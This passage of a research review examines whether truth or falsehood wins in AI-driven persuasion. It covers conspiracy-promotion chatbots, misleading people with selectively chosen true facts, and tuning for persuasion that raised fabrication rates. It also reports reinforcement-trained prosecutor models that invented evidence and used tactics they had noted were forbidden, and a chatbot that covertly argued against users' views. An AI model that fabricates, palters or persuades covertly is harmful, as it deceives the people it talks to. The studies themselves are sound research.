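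In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a second conversation, and their new disbelief persisted. This is better evidence of a truth advantage, because the same kind of check reversed the false belief but not the more accurate one. But the second AI's task was to rebut false statements. Nobody in these experiments faced a chatbot told to win them back to the conspiracy, which is what a rival campaign would use.

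### How true facts can mislead

Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its success at debunking them roughly unchanged. When it was promoting a theory, the share of its supporting claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Only the instructions had changed, so the model could evidently already distinguish its dubious claims from its sound ones.

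Under the new instructions, the AI didn't argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of the promoting conversations, often because it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. If the AI had always argued its assigned side, the instructions would therefore have cut the effect from about 12 points to 8. Roughly half of the total reduction came from the AI changing sides and half from weaker arguments.

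The remaining 8 points came from conversations that were mostly accurate. Suppose an inquiry into a plane crash turns up 20 independent facts. Six of them are twice as likely if someone sabotaged the plane, and the other fourteen are twice as likely if an engine failed. A person who starts with even odds and hears all 20 should put the odds of sabotage against engine failure at 2⁶ to 2¹⁴, or 1 to 256. A person who starts with the same odds but hears only the six facts that favour sabotage, all of them true, should put the odds at 64 to 1 in favour, a probability of more than 98%.

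Psychologists use the term "paltering" for deliberately misleading people with true statements. It is hard to catch because a fact-checker who examines the six facts separately will find nothing wrong with any of them. Listeners can protect themselves by asking how the speaker chose the facts, and someone who knew the AI had orders to argue for sabotage would discount all six. But this requires listeners to suspect the source, and participants had little suspicion of the promoting AI.

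Costello and colleagues found that even when the model wasn't told to be accurate, the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracies raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as the average. Results for the newer models were similar. About 41% of Claude's claims in favour of conspiracies were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to show that honesty helps, and they differ in other ways, but lying more did not make Grok and Gemini more persuasive than Claude.

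This weakens the premise that true claims have more evidence behind them. In the conversations with GPT-4o, which typically lasted five to six minutes, a listener heard only about a dozen checkable claims, and the AI chose them. The premise may well still hold for all the evidence that exists.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When asked to promote a conspiracy, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A model like this gives truth an advantage that depends on the developer rather than on the listener's judgement. The other three models complied between 88% and 97% of the time. Developers may also have reasons to weaken this advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that methods which made models more persuasive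 tended to make them less accurate.

### When people can tell that advice is wrong

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test of vigilance because ordinary people have little to check them against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, that were so hard that a group of students choosing between two options got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation measured how much people still followed the AI when, in both groups, it might argue for either a right or a wrong answer.

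When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they weren't told, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. After four conversations with an advisor that was wrong every time, they were not noticeably warier of it in the fifth.

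Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answer. This may be because confident people tend to have reasons for their answer and can compare the AI's argument with them. If so, by recruiting participants who were unsure, Costello and colleagues chose the people least able to tell a good argument from a bad one. A truth advantage in belief could therefore exist among people who know a subject well without appearing in those experiments. Even so, an advantage that excludes undecided people would be of limited use, because rival ideas compete mostly for them.

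Distrust of AI does not give true claims an advantage, because someone who distrusts chatbots is safer from their falsehoods but also learns less from their corrections. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, and trust was among the strongest predictors of how far people moved. Frequent users of AI moved less. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who thought they were talking to a human gave up nearly twice as much of their belief as those who knew it was an AI, and they saw their partner as more neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found that the conversations reduced belief whether the partner was labelled a human or an AI.

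These results fit the earlier game in which players adopted a machine's strange strategy because they could see its score. People judge advice well when they can soon see for themselves how it turned out. For claims about assassinations or vaccine side effects, that feedback usually comes from other people, who may have been talking to chatbots themselves.

### What people are willing to post

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to repeat in public. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and to rate how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models judged whether each post argued for or against the theory. The researchers counted people as willing to post if they rated that likelihood above 50%. They did not ask anyone to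 publish the posts, because they did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

After participants heard the case against their theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI promoted the theory instead, the share willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 with Gemini. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking changed willingness to post about three times as much as promotion did. Across all conversations the ratio was 28, mostly because GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracies.

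Differences in belief can't explain the gap, because the AI had moved belief about equally in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, since earlier research found that sharing false news damages a person's reputation. Someone may come to think a theory is 75% likely and still not want their colleagues to see them say so.

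The belief results suggest that, in the model of two rival ideas, both ideas have about the same chance of being adopted on contact. If people who accept the true account really did talk about it three times as much, its growth rate b would be three times as high, and the false idea would need to last three times as long to keep up. Tuning a message to be more convincing would do little to overcome such a substantial truth advantage.

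The threefold difference may not hold outside the experiment. The researchers asked everyone to write a post, but in ordinary life people choose whether to write one. A person who stops believing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals may write one post and then forget the subject, while a committed believer writes every day. The experiment included no committed believers, and the researchers didn't check what participants wanted to share a month later.

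The experiment also can't separate truth from respectability, because the false side of each argument was nearly always the disreputable one too. If reputation explains the result, the advantage belongs to whatever a person's audience already accepts. On a forum where most members believe a conspiracy theory, someone who posts a debunking risks looking foolish. Likewise, someone who correctly wrote in 1960 that the CIA was secretly giving people LSD would probably have had trouble finding anyone willing to repeat it.

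## What tuning messages for persuasion or attention does to accuracy

If true claims persuade or spread better than false ones, a program that selects messages for their effect will also select for accuracy. Memetics gives no reason to expect true claims to have this advantage. Researchers have tuned language models for persuasion, votes, sales and shares, and checked how the tuning affected the accuracy of what the models wrote.

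### How tuning works

Tuning repeats three steps. A language model writes several candidate messages. An audience, or a program that predicts an audience's response, scores them. The tuning program may then send the winner, train the model on past winners so that later candidates resemble them, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring messages more likely over many rounds.

Suppose a model writes k candidates and the program sends the one with the highest score. If scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve, then

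expected change in accuracy = r × M(k)

Picking the highest-scoring of k candidate messages changes expected accuracy by r × M(k) standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between score and accuracy among the candidates, and M(k) is how many standard deviations the best of k draws usually lies above the average. M(k) is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If accurate messages score slightly better, with r = 0.1, picking the highest-scoring of 12 raises accuracy by 0.16 standard deviations, and if r = −0.1, it lowers accuracy by the same amount.

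So the procedure itself doesn't favour falsehood. The sign of r depends on what the model tends to write and what the audience responds to, and only experiments can determine it.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

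The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. This reward model then chose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table compares these two methods with two other changes.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
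|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama imitates persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama receives instructions to fabricate | −0.73 | −2.51 |

Choosing replies with a reward model made Llama more persuasive but slightly less accurate. Imitation made it more accurate, perhaps because some of the conversations it copied came from GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes than the smaller Llama model. The changes in persuasion from imitation and from fabrication could easily be due to chance. The largest loss of accuracy came with OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, and nobody outside the company can examine those changes.

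The reward model had a smaller effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest this is because these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

The persuasive set-ups mostly produced many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the eight prompts the researchers tried, the most persuasive told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic prompt, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

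When the most persuasive models made more claims, they also made a larger share of false ones. With the prompt about facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. This is likely because a model soon runs out of claims it can support well and fills the rest of the conversation with doubtful ones.

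In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 15.5 true claims per conversation instead of 4.7, about three times as many, and 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, about seven times as many.

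The inaccurate claims may not be what made the messages persuasive. Instructing Llama to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims. The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A much larger increase might have made the model more or less persuasive.

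Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more directly how much volume matters. They compared newer models with several groups of people, including champion debaters. When they limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation, so the number of claims may not fully explain the drop.

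Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Listeners also hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had made things up.

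Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong argument, in which case the truth of any single claim would barely matter.

Newer models may also make more claims without anyone tuning them to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.0 claims per message from a chatbot given the same persuasion prompt as in the earlier British experiments, which averaged 0.7. The comparison was not controlled.

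### When training rewards belief alone

A reward model that picks from 12 replies can select only from what the language model was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning changes what the language model is likely to write, and it can affect accuracy much more.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence, so any factual claim the list didn't support counted as a fabrication. A second language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

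The smallest prosecutor model raised a juror's probability of guilt from a starting point of 10% by 49 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same training, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the 1804 case of Francis Smith, for example, the evidence described weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith, but a model invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The models also made things up when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

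Some of these inventions were mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether the evidence supported them. As training went on, the models more often accepted their inventions as real evidence, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. But ignorance was not the main problem, because the models still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics after extra training had made them almost perfect at recognising fabrications.

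Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic, their use fell by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Training the models first on 614 clean examples written by a stronger model improved the results. Use of the tactics then fell by 72% for one prosecutor and 61% for the other, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%. Merely describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it.

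These results seem to contradict the finding that fabrication did not help persuade people. One explanation is that the juror was a language model, which may have been easier to fool than a person. Another is that the trials limited the supply of true claims. A chatbot arguing about housing policy can look for another real statistic, but a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can add to it only by inventing something. If making more claims is more persuasive, fabrication will help persuade once the true claims run out, even if a false claim is no more convincing than a true one.

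### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each source. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both versions and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the comments.

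GPT-4o compared new messages with their sources and looked for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each one.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Trained on winners | With text feedback | Llama: before | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
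| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts, or about three extra posts in a hundred. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the other increases are tiny, such as the 16% rise in Qwen's unsafe encouragement, which amounts to about three messages out of 1,024. Populism is a matter of tone as much as accuracy, so it is weak evidence of whether tuning makes messages false.

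The models did not always get the gain that the word "bargain" implies. After training with text feedback, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.5% of the time, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%.

The errors were often small additions that made a message more specific. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not check the number against the article. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

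Only the sales task included a test of whether real people preferred the trained messages. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated customers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch sounds better. It doesn't show whether real voters or readers would have rewarded the disinformation.

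The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. They repeated the experiments, describing them by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average. Disinformation in elections, which had risen with the biographies, did not change on average, and disinformation in social media rose in only one of four cases.

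### Rewriting posts to be shared

A program tuned for shares can leave the facts in a post alone and change only how the post presents them. *Designed to Spread* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used more than 11 million posts about films and the Paris Olympics to train a program that predicts whether one user will pass on another's post. A second program learned to raise the predicted spread by turning up or down six features of a post, including emotion, storytelling and practical value, and GPT-4 rewrote the post to match.

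The reward combined the predicted gain with similarity to the original:

reward = √(gain in predicted spread × similarity)

With this reward, predicted spread rose by 20.7%. It rose by 22.0% when Qian and colleagues dropped the similarity term, so staying close to the original meaning reduced the gain only slightly. GPT-4 raised predicted spread by 14.0% when it was only asked to rewrite the posts, so most of the improvement needed no tuning. The posts were also easy to improve, because the researchers had chosen the 40 out of 200 with the lowest predicted spread.

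One hundred users of X then compared original posts and images with edited versions, and 62% of the time they said they would rather share the edited one. They did not share anything, so this measures only their willingness to share.

The program measured a rewrite's similarity to the original by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts, which can miss factual errors. Changing 78 deaths to 80, for example, would hardly affect the result. And if the original post is false, a faithful rewrite spreads the same falsehood further. The experiment shows that tuning for shares need not add errors, but false posts can get the same help from it as true ones.

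### When ideas become cheap to produce

Accuracy could fall across a whole population even if no individual message became less accurate. *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* (McAdams, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a model in which producers earn money each time someone keeps one of their ideas. People encounter ideas from producers and from each other, and decide whether to keep each one based on an imperfect hint about whether it is true and on how reliable that kind of source usually is.

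In McAdams's numerical example, 20% of new ideas are true. Keeping a true idea is worth 4 and keeping a false one costs 2, so it pays to keep an idea if the chance p that it is true satisfies

4p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above one third. Given how informative the hints are, people keep about 42% of the true ideas they get from producers and 12% of the false ones. After this single check, 48% of the ideas they keep are true. They pass these on, and the next listeners check them again. In cultural attraction theory, retelling changes an idea, but here it works only as a filter. With production at a fixed rate, the share of true ideas among everything people believe settles at about 74%.

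When ideas become easier to produce, more of them compete for the same attention, so each one passes through fewer people and gets fewer checks. What people hear from each other becomes less reliable, so they give it less attention and check it even less.

The next table shows McAdams's results when production costs fall by a fifth. In one version of the model, paying attention to other people takes steadily more effort the more of it someone does. In the other, each encounter takes the same effort up to a limit, so people give either as much attention as they can or almost none.

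| Production cost | True share, gradual attention | True share, all-or-nothing attention | Producers' profit, all-or-nothing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 0.376 |
| 1/9 | 64.4% | 66.3% | 0.412 |
| 1/10 | 63.5% | 49.9% | 0.190 |

In the all-or-nothing version, the first cut in costs does little harm, but after the second, people stop listening to each other, and producers lose more than half their profit because their ideas no longer spread. This happens even though nobody has lied or tuned anything, and new ideas are just as likely to be true as before. McAdams concludes that institutions that limit the number of new ideas, such as academic journals, can make people's beliefs more accurate even if the editors can't tell which ideas are true.

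McAdams also considers producers who can choose how accurate to be. Accuracy adds most to their profit when people are unsure what to believe. In the example, if a third of what people hear is true, they keep 69% of true ideas and 31% of false ones. If 95% is true, they trust almost everything and keep more than 99% of both. If only 5% is true, they keep 4% of true ideas and 0.3% of false ones, so even a true idea earns very little. A producer who cares only about profit therefore has little reason to pay for accuracy when almost everything people hear is true or almost everything is false. So profit alone can't keep a population's beliefs almost entirely true, and a population full of falsehoods may stay that way.

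In the model, people judge sources better than they have in experiments. They always know how reliable each kind of source is on average, whereas the volunteers who talked to an AI that was wrong four times in a row did not become noticeably warier of it. Less perceptive people would accept more false ideas, but they would also be slower to stop listening to each other. Since the collapse happens because people stop listening, it is hard to say whether the model is too optimistic.

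AI may also make it easier to pay attention to what other people believe. McAdams finds that when this becomes easier, ideas go through more checks and the share of true ones rises. In this model, tools for following and weighing other people's ideas would therefore work against the drop in accuracy that easier text generation causes.

### When tuning and truth conflict

Tuning lowers accuracy when false material improves the score, or accompanies something that does, and the scoring doesn't penalise falsehood. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on what is scored. If a program scored financial advice by how much money people had a year later, accurate advice would tend to win. But programs usually score messages by immediate reactions, which are weak evidence of truth unless the audience can check the message on the spot.

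A campaign with more good evidence can make more claims before it has to invent any. This may be why instructing GPT-4o to be accurate took away most of its success at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its debunking. A rule against false claims hinders a false idea much more than a true one, but the audience in these experiments did not enforce such a rule, so whoever trained or instructed the model had to.

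False ideas don't necessarily win without such a rule. These experiments measured whether the claims in a message were accurate, not whether the idea it supported was true, and most of the political statements were opinions. A message can make false claims in support of a true idea, as when a prosecutor invents evidence against someone who is guilty. If the advocates of a true idea and of its false rival both tune only for persuasion, both may fill their messages with errors without either idea gaining on the other.

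The true idea could still suffer in the long run. Someone who accepts it because of an invented statistic may drop it on learning that the statistic is false, even though better evidence exists. In the model of two rival ideas, careless tuning would then raise both the true idea's growth rate b and its loss rate m, but its advocates' scores would show only the increase in b.

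## Whether tuned ideas spread and last outside the laboratory

The audiences in the tuning experiments were simulated or had agreed to take part, often for pay. Outside an experiment, people may be busy with something else when a message appears, and those it persuades may change their minds again over the following months. Social media records show which claims people share unprompted. Follow-up surveys and field experiments show how long AI persuasion lasts and whether it reaches people at all.

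### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that falsehoods spread better than truths is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study traced retweets, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About three million people took part in about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original post and all its retweets. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

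On average, the people who spread false claims had fewer followers and used Twitter less than those who spread true ones. After allowing for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Bots spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from people. The researchers suspected novelty was the reason, because the false claims differed more from what users had recently seen and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust.

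The false cascades also had a different shape, with longer chains of people retweeting each other. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed that this was almost entirely because the false cascades were larger. A cascade of 10,000 retweets will usually contain longer chains than a cascade of 100, whatever it is about. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape nearly disappeared. Falsehoods seem to spread further because people are more likely to pass them on, not because they spread in a different way.

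A modest difference in that likelihood can make a large difference in the size of a cascade. Suppose each person who shares a true claim leads 0.5 others to share it, on average. Those lead to another 0.25, and so on, so the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 shares. If people are 70% more likely to pass on a false claim, each sharer leads 0.85 others to share it, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 shares.

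Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a routine report that nobody doubts, so the study compared contested claims that turned out true with ones that turned out false. Vosoughi and colleagues partly addressed this by having students rate a second sample of about 13,000 cascades that the fact-checking organisations had not checked, and they found the same pattern.

These results seem to conflict with the mock-post experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which debunking changed what people were willing to post much more than promotion did. But those participants had just heard one side of an argument for several minutes and then had to write something themselves, whereas people can retweet a surprising story in a second without having an opinion about whether it is true.

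### How much misinformation people see

Even if a false story spreads better than a true one, false stories could still be a small part of what people see. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that they are a small part, and that people's reluctance to believe reliable news is the larger problem. Suppose 5 of every 100 news items someone sees are false, and the person believes 30% of the false items and 60% of the reliable ones. The person then has 1.5 false beliefs and 57 true ones. Persuading them to believe just under 62% of the reliable items instead of 60% would add 1.5 true beliefs, which is as large an improvement as eliminating every false belief.

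The real share may be much lower than 5%. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, mainly because people spend most of their media time on things other than news. Exposure is also very uneven. During the 2016 American election, 1% of the Twitter users studied by Grinberg and colleagues accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

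Counts like these depend on lists of unreliable outlets or on fact-checkers' verdicts, so they miss true stories that mislead. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that on Facebook in early 2021, vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged ones. The main reason was that far more people saw the unflagged stories, many of which came from mainstream outlets. One accurately reported that a doctor had died after a COVID-19 vaccination but gave readers no idea how rare that was.

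The low share of outright fabrication is evidence against the fear that falsehoods automatically crowd out truth. Any advantage falsehoods have in retweets has not outweighed the much larger output and audiences of ordinary news organisations. But most of these estimates predate language models, and if plausible articles become cheaper to write, that could change how much of the output is false, as it does in McAdams's model.

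### AI-made images and videos

Newer data cover AI-generated pictures. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can write notes on posts they consider misleading, and the platform displays a note once raters with differing politics agree that it is helpful. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 of these notes, each paired with a misleading post that contained images or videos. They sorted the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned (a genuine picture with a false description).

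They called a post viral if its likes, retweets and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. For each category they then calculated

virality share = category's share of viral posts / category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means a category goes viral in proportion to how common it is. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while miscaptioned posts were slightly below 1. If a sixth of the misleading images in a given month were AI-generated, a value of 1.56 would mean that about a quarter of the viral ones were.

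Every post in the data had a note calling it misleading, so these figures only compare kinds of misleading post and can't show whether AI-made falsehoods spread better than true posts. The factor may also be too high. AI-generated images got their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 for miscaptioned ones. If volunteers are slow to notice AI images, they may never notice the unpopular ones, and popular ones would then be overrepresented in the data.

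Likes accounted for much of the AI posts' popularity, whereas miscaptioned posts drew relatively more retweets and replies. Someone may like a striking picture without believing it or caring whether it is real. Among posts for which a volunteer had written a note, raters agreed on a note for 36% of those with AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% of the other kinds. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws make AI fakes easy to confirm. That advantage may not last, since they also found that automated detectors had become worse at recognising AI images as the generators improved. Earlier research on X found that notes often arrive too late to reduce a post's spread.

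Genuine images and videos with false captions remain the most common type, at 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. Fooling people with a picture never required AI, which may partly explain why AI has changed less here than many people expected.

### AI against expert persuaders

The case for worrying about AI persuasion rests more on conversation, where a model can answer each doubt as it comes up, than on posts on X, which are mostly static. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the most demanding comparison with people so far. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an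 AI.

The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They held a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

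| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but the small improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. This greater volume of information seems to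 explain the AI's lead, which disappeared when the AI was held to human limits on length and speed.

AI has also persuaded people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. However, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. People who learned more from a conversation tended to change their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign. Tuning a chatbot to change opinions may therefore not make it better at getting people to act.

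### How long the effect lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

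The two-idea model assumed that people drop an idea at a constant rate, which doesn't fit these numbers. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect shrinks quickly in the first month, then by roughly a tenth of what remains each month. The studies used different models and issues, and the later figure is imprecise (0.4 to 3.3 points). Still, many people apparently change their answer for a few days or weeks, and a smaller number change their minds for much longer.

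That smaller number is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that attitudes people adopt without much thought usually fade faster. The AI's rapid messages left less time to think, yet its effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

The results for conspiracy beliefs were different. In the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction in belief showed no significant decline after two months. One possible reason is that evidence supported the AI's side, which would mean that true ideas are retained better. Another is that people hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week but seldom hear new ones about the moon landing. Testing which explanation is right would require following people for months after an AI had argued for the false side, which would be hard to justify ethically.

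### When people don't have to listen

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot in conditions closer to ordinary use, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

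Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

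The gap may be smaller in the long run. The covert figure already reflects whatever people forgot or rejected during the eight weeks, while the open conversation came at the end. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded as effects did in the British studies, it would be about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 by the following year. Many people also rarely raise economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. But that lack of chances is a large part of Kalla's point, since a persuader outside the laboratory doesn't get to choose the topic.

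Campaigns had a reason to try AI persuasion on the public in the 2026 American midterm elections, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that it worked. The best evidence comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reported that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in contact for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as in the British experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

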